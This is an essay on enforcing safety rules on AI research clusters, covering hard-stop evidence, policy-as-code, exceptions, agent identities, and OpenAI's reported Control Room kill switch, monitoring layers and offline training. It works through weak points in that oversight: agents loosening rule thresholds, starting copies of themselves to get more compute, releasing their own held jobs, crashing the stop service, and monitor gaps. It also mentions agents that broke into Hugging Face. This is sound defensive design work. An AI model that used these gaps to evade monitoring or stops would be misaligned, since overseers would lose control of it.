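The best experimental evidence on hard stops comes from medicine. Doctors often order drugs through software that warns them about dangerous combinations. They ignore many of these warnings, especially ones that seem clinically unimportant, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

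Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested a stronger measure in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, published in 2010. One group continued with standard practice. The other received a "nearly hard stop" that made it difficult to order warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

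The clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, and 342 of them generated alerts, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The trial counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. The hard stop therefore changed prescribing greatly, although clinicians still reordered the drug after more than two in five of its alerts.

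The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed. Only some of the 342 alerts were in the hard-stop group, so more than one in every 100 hard stops delayed treatment. The trigger was already about as narrow as it could be, covering a single pair of drugs with a known interaction, so the four patients needed a faster way to get an exception.

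Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the hospital trial's control group, clinicians reordered the drug about 86% of the time, but that figure comes from one drug pair under standard practice, so it isn't a general override rate.

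On the other hand, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. Most of the alerts interrupted the doctor, so interruptions can evidently work. But better compliance with a rule doesn't guarantee a better outcome: the review also mentions a study in which surgical infections rose after hospitals introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment.

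Some of this should apply to research clusters. A stop that is hard to bypass will probably change behaviour more than a warning, and even a narrow stop will sometimes delay urgent work. Global Family Doctor's *Unintended effects of a computerized alert to prevent drug interactions* (2010) quotes Strom and his colleagues as concluding that such measures need "formal evaluation and monitoring for unintended consequences". A laboratory could do this by recording how long each hold lasts and what it delays, and by giving someone other than the rule's author the power to suspend the rule, as the review board did.

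The hospital's numbers don't apply to research clusters. A patient may need a drug within hours, while most training runs can wait until the next day. The clinicians decided whether to reorder the drug, often with information about the patient that the software lacked. On a cluster, the decision is made by a separate reviewer, who may know less about the experiment than the researcher does. The hospital's rule also concerned a drug interaction that doctors already understood, whereas a laboratory may hold a job because nobody knows what the new model can do.

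### Are the false alarms worth it?

The main argument for tolerating false alarms is that some harms are permanent and a delay usually isn't. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the laboratory holds about 22 harmless jobs for each one that needs review. If every hold lasts four hours, those 22 jobs wait a total of 88 hours and take up less than four hours of reviewers' time. That delay and review time are minor compared with a leak of model weights, though most warranted holds would prevent something less serious. Holds may also add less delay than this, because a large job often has to wait for GPUs anyway, and a reviewer can read it in the meantime.

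But this calculation assumes that reviewers read the 23rd job as carefully as the first. When 96% of holds are false alarms, releasing a job without reading it is nearly always the right decision, and reviewers may get into the habit of doing so. Suppose they recognise half of the dangerous jobs when they face 418 holds a day, and 90% when they face 38. They would then stop nine dangerous jobs a day under the broad rule and 16 under the narrow one. Even if the narrow rule flagged only 14 of the 20 dangerous jobs, they would stop 12 or 13. These recognition rates are invented, and the medical studies don't supply real ones for research jobs, but they show how reviewers can stop more dangerous jobs under a narrow rule even if it flags fewer of them.

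A manager can't detect this habit from the release rate, because careful reviewers would also release about 96% of the jobs held by the broad rule. A better test is to occasionally submit a job that clearly should be refused, without telling the reviewers, and see whether they release it. The system should block the test job from running even if they do.

Lost machine time is a weaker objection, since it depends mostly on how the laboratory implements the hold. If 418 jobs a day each reserved eight GPUs during a four-hour review, the cluster would lose 13,376 GPU-hours a day, the same as leaving 557 GPUs idle around the clock. Holding jobs before they reserve any GPUs avoids nearly all of this loss. It doesn't avoid the loss from interrupting jobs that are already running, so a rule that pauses them needs better evidence than one that delays their start.

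There is a strong case for holding the 64-GPU job, because the harm could be permanent and the researcher has two ways to avoid the wait. The case for a rule that holds every job that lacks classifiers is much weaker, because many of those jobs have no tools or outside connection, and recording them would be enough.

Some jobs also reduce risk, and delaying them can be dangerous. A test of a model's hacking skills may need to run with the classifiers off, and until it finishes, other teams may keep using that model when it belongs in a higher capability tier. Such a test still needs a closed network and a reviewer, but it should go to the front of the review queue.

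## How should the rules be written, introduced and changed?

AI companies write their safety policies in ordinary prose, so somebody has to turn them into conditions that a scheduler can check. The programming is easy, but deciding what a word like "sufficiently" means for a particular job is harder, and an engineer who decides that alone is making company policy. Once a rule is running, it needs tests, an owner and a way to grant exceptions. The people and agents it restricts shouldn't be able to rewrite it.

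### One sentence from OpenAI's framework

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe how they test models for severe risks and what they do about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes these policies side by side. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a rule that applies directly to research jobs. If a model under development "reaches a Critical capability threshold", OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model.

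| Part of the sentence | In code | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A model under development | Any stored checkpoint with no release date | Whether a released model counts again when a researcher fine-tunes it |
| Reaches a Critical threshold | `capability_tier == "critical"` | Which evidence puts a model in that tier |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks | No equivalent | Which controls are enough, and for which jobs |
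| During development | Every job that reads the weights or requests output | Whether later work on stored output counts |
| Whatever the plans for release | The rule never checks release plans | Nothing |

A laboratory might end up with this rule:

```
rule "critical-model":
    when    = tier(job.base_model) in ["critical", "unknown"]
    require = job.outbound_network == "closed"
              and job.classifiers == "on"
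              and job.cluster in secured_clusters
    else    = hold(job, reviewer = safety_rota.on_duty)
```

The three conditions after `require` are one interpretation of "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's sentence doesn't imply that three controls are enough or that these are the right ones. Because a scheduler can check all three instantly, people may come to assume that any job that passes complies with the policy. The rule should therefore include a comment that quotes the original sentence and names whoever chose the conditions.

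Assigning a model to a tier also takes judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets Californian and EU law, puts a model in its highest tier for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Code can't check this criterion until someone decides how many systems count as "many". Microsoft's policy has the same problem with "significant capability uplift", where uplift means how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do.

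Companies disagree about how far to replace qualitative risk thresholds with numbers. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. METR reports that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers. Scores are easy to enforce, but even a precise score can measure the wrong skill.

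OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. People then weigh other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and reach what the company calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Software can change a model's tier to `unknown` as soon as a score passes the preset level, so that the rule above applies while people decide.

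The preset level should allow for chance variation in scores. If the level is 40 correct answers out of 100 hacking problems, a model that would solve 45% of such problems on average still has about a 13% chance of scoring below it. Lowering the level to 35 reduces that chance to about 2%. OpenAI adds safety margins when it reviews its tiers, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. By the same reasoning, software should be able to raise a model's tier automatically, but only a person should be able to lower it.

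OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the company bases its thresholds. A group like that is unlikely to review scheduler code, but it can approve each line of a table like the one above. An engineer who later wants to remove the closed network requirement from the rule can then see whose decision they would be reversing.

### How strictly to apply a rule

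The same condition can produce a log entry, a warning or a refusal. Sentinel, the policy language from the cloud infrastructure software company HashiCorp, keeps this choice separate from the rule itself. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* defines three settings. An advisory rule may fail, but the system shows or logs a warning. A soft mandatory rule must pass unless somebody overrides it. A hard mandatory rule must always pass, and the only way around it is to remove it.

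Keeping the enforcement level separate from the rule lets a laboratory use one rule in several places. The rule for critical models could be advisory on a cluster that holds only old, weak models and hard mandatory on the cluster that holds the newest model. HashiCorp's *Sentinel and Terraform Enterprise Policy as Code* uses a ban on creating machines outside business hours as an example of a soft mandatory rule, because such a ban needs a failsafe. Only an operator with the right permissions can override the ban, which makes the override a gate.

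Policy engines for Kubernetes have similar settings, according to Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations*, the documentation for Gatekeeper, and Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*.

| Effect on the job | Sentinel | Gatekeeper | Kubernetes' own policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs; the system keeps a record | Advisory | `dryrun` | `Audit` |
| Runs; the user sees a warning | Advisory | `warn` | `Warn` |
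| Stops unless somebody overrides the rule | Soft mandatory | None | None |
| Stops | Hard mandatory | `deny` | `Deny` |

Neither Kubernetes system has an overridable level, so the laboratory has to write the override into the rule's condition. For example, the rule could allow a job whose `approval` tag matches an entry in the approval records.

The defaults also differ. If an engineer forgets to set a rule's enforcement level, Sentinel treats the rule as advisory and only warns about violations, while Gatekeeper blocks jobs that violate it.

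### Record, warn, enforce

New rules usually start at the mildest level of enforcement. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends testing new rules with `dryrun` or `warn` before switching to `deny`, so that a badly configured rule doesn't disrupt anyone's work. In `dryrun`, Gatekeeper lists the violations it finds but changes nothing.

Suppose a laboratory records violations of its new rule for two weeks and finds 400 a day. In a sample, three quarters come from one evaluation template that never sets the `classifiers` tag. Somebody fixes the template, and the number falls to 100 a day. The laboratory then shows warnings for two weeks so that researchers can correct their own files. It turns on the hold when most of the remaining violations are jobs that a reviewer would want to see.

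A recording phase can also fail unnoticed, because a rule with a typo may record no violations. With `failurePolicy` set to `Fail`, Kubernetes responds to an error in the rule as it would to a violation. During the recording phase that response is only a log entry, so `Fail` exposes the typo and blocks nothing. With `Ignore`, the log stays empty and the team may conclude that everybody complies.

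The main objection to this rollout for risk rules is that dangerous jobs keep running for a month. Google Cloud also suggests switching from `deny` to `warn` during a platform upgrade, which would be a poor time to stop holding agents with open internet access. A laboratory that has kept its job records can instead test the new rule against last month's requests, which takes an afternoon and doesn't require letting dangerous jobs run. The test won't show how people will respond to the rule, so a short warning phase is still useful where the harm is reversible. If the harm is irreversible, the laboratory should test the rule on old requests, fix the obvious false alarms and enforce it the same day.

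### What surveys found about approvals

Chan's preference for guardrails over gates was based on experience, but there is also survey evidence on gates from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals. *State of DevOps 2019* examined organisations in which significant software changes need approval from a senior manager or an external board. Respondents in these organisations were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, DORA's term for those who do worst on measures of how fast and how reliably they release software.

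The survey found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. Adding approvals was linked to slower releases in larger batches, which were in turn linked to more failures. A clear process seemed to help. Respondents who knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted", and were confident of getting through them in good time, were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers.

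These are correlations between survey answers, and poor performance could lead to approvals rather than the reverse. Unlike the hospital trial of hard stops, the survey didn't assign anyone to a process at random. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which would link approvals to poor performance even if the approvals did no harm. Speed is also part of how DORA measures performance, so a week-long review counts against a team even when it catches a problem.

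Later surveys add more context than confirmation. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) reports that teams with faster code reviews have 50% higher delivery performance, but cautions that speeding up reviews won't help a team whose delays are elsewhere. In the *2020 State of DevOps Report*, Puppet and CircleCI (2020), which sell automation tools, found that the firms with the most effective change management relied more on automated tests and much less on manual approval.

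DORA's 2024 survey linked AI use to lower throughput and stability, although about 75% of respondents said AI made them more productive, according to the software industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025). The 2025 survey drew nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI use was now linked to higher throughput, but often also to lower stability where a team's foundations were weak. This risk to stability is a reason to have good automatic checks. The 2025 report can't directly update the 2019 result about approvals because, as RedMonk notes, it dropped the low-to-elite performance groups.

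The surveys also cover failures that a team can usually reverse. A laboratory might reasonably accept slower research to slightly reduce the risk of leaked weights, and DORA has no data on whether a gate would reduce that risk.

DORA's practical advice is also more favorable to gates than its headline number. *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by colleagues close to the work, with automatic checks and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It warns against treating every change alike, because that leaves reviewers less attention for the changes that need it. The 2019 report also suggests automatically blocking any change that raises computing costs beyond a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. A compute cap that holds large jobs works in much the same way.

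### When people act on a warning

Facebook's experience gives a more direct reason to show warnings at submission. Its tool Infer finds likely bugs in code without running it. At first, Infer ran every night on all of Facebook's Android code. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*.

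The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis was the same as before, and so was its false alarm rate, which the team put below 20%. Developers explained that a report about old code made them stop their current work and reconstruct a different problem. Such a report might also reach someone who had never worked on that code.

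The comparison wasn't randomised, and the first group of issues was small. Timing also wasn't the only difference, because the nightly run covered old code while the comments concerned problems that a developer had just introduced. But the gap between nearly zero and 70% is large enough that timing and relevance together probably explain most of it.

Job submission is the cluster's equivalent of code review. A warning from the launcher reaches the researcher while she still has the configuration file open. If she instead got an email about her 64-GPU job the next morning, she would have moved on to other work, and the job's agent would have been online all night. The check must also be quick. Facebook aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per code change and thought an hour could be too late, but a person waiting to submit a job will expect an answer in seconds.

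Google sets explicit limits on false alarms from its code checks. As of 2018, if a check commented on code under review, up to 10% of its reports could be false alarms, meaning reports that developers didn't consider a real problem. Checks that stopped the code from building could have no false alarms. Developers could click a "Not useful" button, and if they did so too often, Google switched the check off until its author improved it. Complaints were informative even when the check was right. About once a week, somebody disputed a correct warning about a formatting function, until the team reworded the message.

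A risk rule could rarely meet the 10% limit. In the laboratory with 20,000 jobs a day, 20 of them dangerous, a check that caught 18 would meet the limit only if it held no more than two harmless jobs a day. Facebook accepted more false alarms for security and privacy problems than for bugs that crash an app, which seems right for risk rules too. It would also be wrong to switch off a noisy rule that guards against permanent harm. A laboratory can still set a threshold for action. For example, if more than half of the jobs a rule holds in a month turn out to be harmless, its owner would have to narrow the rule or explain why not.

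False alarms are hard to count because somebody has to investigate each alarm. Facebook instead tracked how often people acted on a report and which bugs the tools turned out to have missed. A laboratory could count how often a researcher changes a job after a warning. But a researcher can make a warning disappear by changing a tag, so the count should include only changes that the system can measure, such as closing the job's network access.

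### Testing the rules

A mistake in a rule can stop all work on a cluster. Robbert (2021), in *Testing Lua job submit plugins*, worried that an error in a submission script might prevent users from submitting any jobs, so he asked other Slurm administrators how to check one in advance. One administrator tried scripts on a separate test cluster, another had written automated tests, and a third built a small cluster out of containers. Two administrators limited new behaviour to chosen user accounts on the live cluster, so that a mistake would affect nobody else.

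One of the replies to Robbert added that Slurm rereads the script every time it runs, so an edit takes effect as soon as somebody saves it. Slurm's fallback to the last working version helps only if the new script is invalid. Suppose an engineer types `job.gpus <= 8` instead of `job.gpus >= 8`. The script is still valid, so Slurm would run it, reject every small untagged job and let the 64-GPU job through.

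A set of made-up jobs would catch this before it reached the cluster:

```
test "unscreened-agent-online":
    gpus=64 tools=on  classifiers=off     network=open    -> hold
    gpus=64 tools=on  classifiers=partial network=open    -> hold
    gpus=64 tools=on  classifiers=on      network=open    -> run
    gpus=64 tools=on  classifiers=off     network=closed  -> run
    gpus=64 (no tags)                     network=open    -> deny
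    gpus=1  (no tags)                     network=closed  -> run
```

The last line addresses Robbert's worry by failing if the rule blocks ordinary small jobs. The second line exists because an earlier version of the rule missed models with half their safeguards off. Whenever a rule lets through a job it should have stopped, somebody should add that job to the tests so that a later edit can't bring the mistake back.

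Version control makes the tests hard to skip. With Sentinel, a team can propose a rule change as a pull request and run the tests before anyone merges it, as InfoQ (2017) describes. Comments in the code can record why a rule exists. HashiCorp also supplies a simulator for trying rules outside the live system. The cluster should load rules only from the merged version, because an administrator who edits the live file directly bypasses review and testing.

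### Exceptions, overrides and review dates

Some jobs have good reasons to break a rule. A team that measures hacking skill may need the classifiers off for six weeks. If it has to request approval for every job, reviewers will read the same explanation dozens of times. If an engineer adds the team's name to the condition in the rule, the exception could outlast the project and perhaps the team. It should be a separate record instead:

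```
exception to "critical-model":
    project     = "cyber-evals"
    allows      = classifiers "off"
    unchanged   = closed network, secured cluster
    owner       = the project's lead
    approved_by = safety team, two people
    expires     = after 6 weeks
    reason      = "Classifiers block the attacks we need to measure."
```

An exception lifts one condition and leaves the others in force. When it expires, that condition applies again automatically, and the system can warn the owner a week before. The system also has to check how long each job will run, since otherwise a two-week job submitted on the last day would keep running after the exception expired.

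Expiry dates keep the number of active exceptions manageable. A laboratory that grants ten exceptions a month has 120 active after a year if none expires, but about 20 if each lasts two months. If many teams request the same exception, the rule probably needs changing.

Emergencies need a faster way to get past a rule. In the hospital trial, even a narrow hard stop delayed urgent treatment, and a cluster rule could likewise block a job that somebody needs to contain an incident. At a minimum, an override should work like Sentinel's soft mandatory level, which lets only people with a particular permission override a rule and records who did. HashiCorp points out that the person who overrides the rule can't later deny it.

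A laboratory could also limit each override to one job, require a written reason, alert a second person immediately and review the decision the next working day. If a rule is hard mandatory, staff can only get around it in an emergency by deleting it, which removes it for every job until somebody remembers to restore it. For that reason, few rules should be hard mandatory. DORA recommends making the normal approval process fast enough for emergencies, which would reduce the need for overrides.

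In an emergency, one person on duty should be able to tighten a rule to stop a whole class of jobs without waiting for a colleague. A mistake could halt the cluster, so the emergency rule should lapse after a day unless a second person confirms it.

Every rule also needs a date by which its owner reviews it. The eight-GPU threshold may make sense this year but cover almost no jobs, or almost all of them, after the next hardware purchase. The owner should look at how many jobs the rule held, how many of those needed review, which exceptions people requested and what the rule missed. If the owner misses the date, the rule should stay in force and the system should alert the owner's manager. An exception should expire if its review is missed, so that forgetting either review leaves the cluster under the stricter policy.

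Some events should bring a rule's review date forward. OpenAI says that when it accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. A rule could have a similar list of conditions, such as the introduction of a new kind of sandbox or a model moving up a tier. Reviewers should also be able to remove rules. DORA's warning about adding process after each failure applies here, because a laboratory that writes a rule after every incident and never deletes one will eventually hold jobs for reasons nobody remembers.

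### Whose job is it when an agent submits it?

Many regulations require separation of duties, which means somebody other than the author must approve a change. DORA argues that ordinary code review can meet this requirement if the system records the author and the approver and verifies who they are. This works less well when agents write the code. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to loosen a rule and then approves its pull request. The record has two names, but only one person made the decision. The system should treat an agent's work as the work of whoever directed it, so that person can't approve it.

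A change to a risk rule needs a second human, even if a second agent has checked it. The second agent may run on the same model as the first and miss the same things, or follow instructions from the same researcher. It can still help by finding mistakes.

If an agent submits jobs through a researcher's account, the scheduler can't distinguish her work from the agent's, and the agent has all her permissions. When she is the reviewer on duty, the agent could release its own held job. A shared account for all agents avoids this but hides who is responsible for each job, because all their jobs have the same submitter.

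It is better to give each agent session its own identity, tied to a human owner:

```
submitted_by = agent-session-4812
started_by   = agent-session-4790
owner        = the researcher
may          = submit jobs, read its own logs
may not      = release holds, grant exceptions, merge rule changes
expires      = after 24 hours
```

The second line is there because agents can start other agents. A new session should never have more permissions than the one that started it, and all sessions should draw on their owner's compute budget. Otherwise an agent that had used up its allowance could get another by starting a copy of itself. The owner also needs a limit on how many sessions she can be responsible for, since having her name on 500 of them is little evidence that she knows what they are doing.

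An agent can weaken a rule without bad intentions. If it is told to get a job running and has permission to edit the rules, it can do so by changing `job.gpus >= 8` to `job.gpus >= 80`, and in a long pull request the extra zero looks like maintenance. People under deadline pressure can do the same. Researchers and their agents should therefore be able to read the rules and propose changes, since they are the first to notice when a rule misfires, but someone who isn't waiting for the job should decide whether to accept those changes.

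This restriction has to cover everything that affects a rule's outcome, not only the file that contains the rules. Moving `coder-12` from `critical` to `standard` exempts its jobs as effectively as deleting the rule for critical models. So does adding a machine to the list of secured clusters, granting an exception or removing a failing test. Changes to tiers, lists and exceptions should require approval by more than one person, which OpenAI lists among its protections for unreleased weights.

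The safety team needs limits too, because it runs its own experiments. A member of the team shouldn't approve an exception for her own project, even if she wrote the rule. In a small laboratory, where everybody works on everything, the best option may be to let any two people change a rule as long as neither has a job that depends on it. Administrators with root access can still edit the live rules directly. The laboratory can't easily prevent that, but a separate system that those administrators don't control can compare the live rules with the approved version every few minutes and report any difference.

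## What have AI laboratories built?

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut a research job off from the models it uses. OpenAI says the system connects every research job that generates model output, from agent training and evaluations to data processing. It gives each job an identity, ties agent work to an approval and enforces stops at a point that researchers don't control. In the months before the announcement, the company also added rules on isolation, monitoring and internet access. Nearly all the evidence about these measures comes from OpenAI.

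### How Control Room stops a job

The system has three parts: the job, the inference engine and the central service. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* (in Spanish), one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Each request therefore needs a label showing which job it came from. If the safety team approved the 64-GPU job, it would go through the steps that ETV Bharat lists:

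1. The job registers with Control Room, names the approved safety case it belongs to and requests an identifier.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier, called a `job_id`.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request and its `job_id` to an inference engine.
4. Before generating anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
5. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

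In simplified form, the engine's side of this is a few lines:

```
on request(job_id, prompt):
    if control_room.may_continue(job_id) == "yes":
        return model.generate(prompt)
    else:
        refuse()
```

A stop order takes effect on every engine and model that the job uses, while other jobs on the same engines keep running. In all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning jobs with frontier models, a second model reviews what the first one does. If a problem is serious enough, the monitoring system can send the stop order without human involvement.

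The link to a safety case looks weaker than the stop, because the job's own code declares the safety case when it registers. A copied configuration file could cite a case written for a different experiment, and the system would catch the mistake only if it compared the job with the conditions in the case, such as a closed network. A stop also applies to only one identifier. If the researcher's coding agent resubmitted the same code after a stop, the new job could get a new identifier unless somebody had also withdrawn the safety case.

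### Thirty-five seconds from the order

OpenAI says a job loses the ability to make progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving a stop order, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay comes from caching, because the system checks every request but may use a stored permission that is some seconds old.

Storing permissions reduces the load on the central service. If 100,000 combinations of job and engine are active at once, the service handles about 3,300 queries a second when each stored permission lasts 30 seconds, compared with 100,000 when it lasts one second. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

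At 1,000 tokens a second on each GPU, 64 GPUs would generate about 2.2 million tokens in 35 seconds. That hardly matters if a model is slowly learning bad behavior during training, but an agent that has found a password can send it out with one command.

Deciding to stop a training run can take much longer than stopping it. Diario TI reports that one run in September continued for about two and a half hours after an alert, because it didn't stop automatically as expected and staff were unsure whether to end it. Control Room may fix the failure to stop automatically, but it can't resolve disagreement about whether a run should continue.

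Control Room fails closed, so an agent that crashed it to avoid being stopped would also cut off its own output. At the time of the announcement, this design covered all research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

### What a stop at the engine leaves running

OpenAI put the stop check in the inference engine because researchers' code is decentralised and changes often, while inference passes through a few uniform code paths. A stop command inside the training programs would work only if every team included it and maintained it through each rewrite. With the check in the engine, even a badly broken experiment stops receiving model output when somebody stops it.

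But the rest of the experiment carries on. If the agent has already started a script that copies files to an outside server, the script can keep running without further model output. As with other ways of stopping a running job, the laboratory also has to close the sandbox and the network connection.

OpenAI describes Control Room's coverage in terms of inference, so the system may not cover jobs that never sample a model, such as fine-tuning on fixed examples, merging two checkpoints, or copying a checkpoint to another folder. The scheduler and the storage system still have to enforce the rules for those jobs.

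Someone could also start an engine without the check. OpenAI's continuous sweeps, some run by agents and some by ordinary programs, can only find such an engine after it starts, so how long it can run undetected depends on how long each sweep takes.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure but not the platform that serves customers. OpenAI says that platform is already more centralised and can withdraw a model quickly, but doesn't say how quickly. On the research clusters, Control Room controls whether a job may keep using a model, while the existing Kubernetes permissions still control what the job can reach.

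### Stricter rules for stronger models

Control Room followed a set of rules that OpenAI had introduced over the summer. After the July shutdown, which followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rules it announced on August 18 depend on the model and the kind of work:

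| Work | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | Continuous monitoring |
| Any use of Astra with tools | Continuous monitoring, since August 7 |
| Work with Astra, and other cyber-related work | The strictest isolation and network controls |

As code, the monitoring requirement might look like this:

```
if job.tools == "on" and monitor(job) != "on":
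    if descends_from(job.base_model, "astra"):
        deny("Astra needs monitoring whenever it uses tools.")
    elif level(job.base_model) >= level("sol")
         and job.work in ["reinforcement-learning", "evaluation"]:
        deny("Turn on monitoring and submit again.")
```

Under this version, an unmonitored data-processing job could use Sol with tools but not Astra. Somebody also has to decide which models are at Sol's level. If fine-tuning brought a small model to that level, the rule would not cover it until a test moved it to a higher tier.

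Isolation included stronger separation for untrusted code, fewer standing privileges and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports tighter protection and encryption of model weights. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet the new standards, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August for an upgraded environment. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because those experiments help it decide how dangerous the model is.

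The 20% monitoring overhead applies only to the inference compute that is monitored. If the 64-GPU job spent 70% of its GPU time generating attempts, monitoring would add about 430 GPU-hours instead of 614. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total overhead is unknown. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

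### From suspicious act to stopped job

By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of software, followed by a human response.

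The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Because the probes can miss things, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of what they clear. If the probes wrongly cleared 200 dangerous sessions, the sample would contain about ten of them. That would help estimate how often the probes fail, but the other 190 would go unexamined.

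For frontier reinforcement learning runs and Codex, OpenAI uses a reviewer model without first running the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to make room for more. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that may need intervention, and another looks at alignment.

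A long turn could give an agent hours without review, and OpenAI said it was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The August rules also set a 30-minute target for issuing an alert, before staff get their 30 minutes to clear it or pause the activity. Together with Control Room, the longest times are:

| Stage | Longest time | Status of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer model reads the agent's latest work | 30 minutes | Planned in October |
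| An alert reaches staff | 30 minutes | Target since August |
| Staff clear the alert or pause the job | 30 minutes | Expected of staff since August |
| Control Room cuts off output | 35 seconds | Maximum reported in November |

If every stage took its full time limit, a job could run for just over an hour and a half after a suspicious act, and Control Room would account for less than 1% of that total. Most cases would presumably take less time, and the monitoring system can skip the third stage by ordering a stop itself. Letting software stop more jobs without waiting for staff would help much more than reducing Control Room's delay to zero, but it would also stop more harmless jobs.

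### Safety cases for training runs

Other industries used safety cases long before AI laboratories did, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release. The case for training is harder to make, because nobody can test the finished model before the training run that produces it.

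On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, leaving out internal and external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what they ask of a training team:

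- Clean the training data, and don't reward a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks.
- Track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run.
- Attack the sandboxes and every service the model could touch, using checkpoints from frontier runs, to find weaknesses.
- Store transcripts in write-once accounts, so that nobody can change them before an investigation.
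- Keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions.

Software could check several of these, such as whether a job writes its transcripts to a write-once account. The guidelines also say it should be easy to identify everything downstream of a misaligned model, including data it generated and answers it graded. A lineage record that covers only parent checkpoints would miss both.

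IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (in Chinese) reports that several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case for approval, and that each should be able to veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the case and any incident response in their performance reviews.

If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one would spot it about 88% of the time. That chance would be closer to 50% if they all relied on the same summary or assumed a colleague had checked the details.

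Senior staff can read a safety case for each frontier run, but not for every job in a cluster that runs thousands a day. Control Room's rule can work at that scale if one case covers many jobs, because people approve the case and software checks that each job cites one. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and six weeks later it was requiring an approved one for every research job with agents. Some of those cases may therefore be less rigorous than those in aviation, and may be short documents that cover a whole class of routine experiments.

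The September guidelines would also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This protects against alerts that nobody sees. However, staff can acknowledge an alert with a click, whereas the August rule requires them to establish that it is false. If a click turns off the automatic pause, the run could continue while the person on duty works out what happened. A second timer would fix this by pausing the run unless someone records a decision in time.

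### Training offline

OpenAI's most restrictive change was to take frontier training off the internet. According to The Insider, training resumed offline on October 1, after the second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an "offline world" enforced by several layers of isolation. The company tested this isolation by having its strongest models attack it. The document also notes that models in development may not yet have had safety and alignment training. OpenAI's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, again makes containment in sandboxes the main protection during research.

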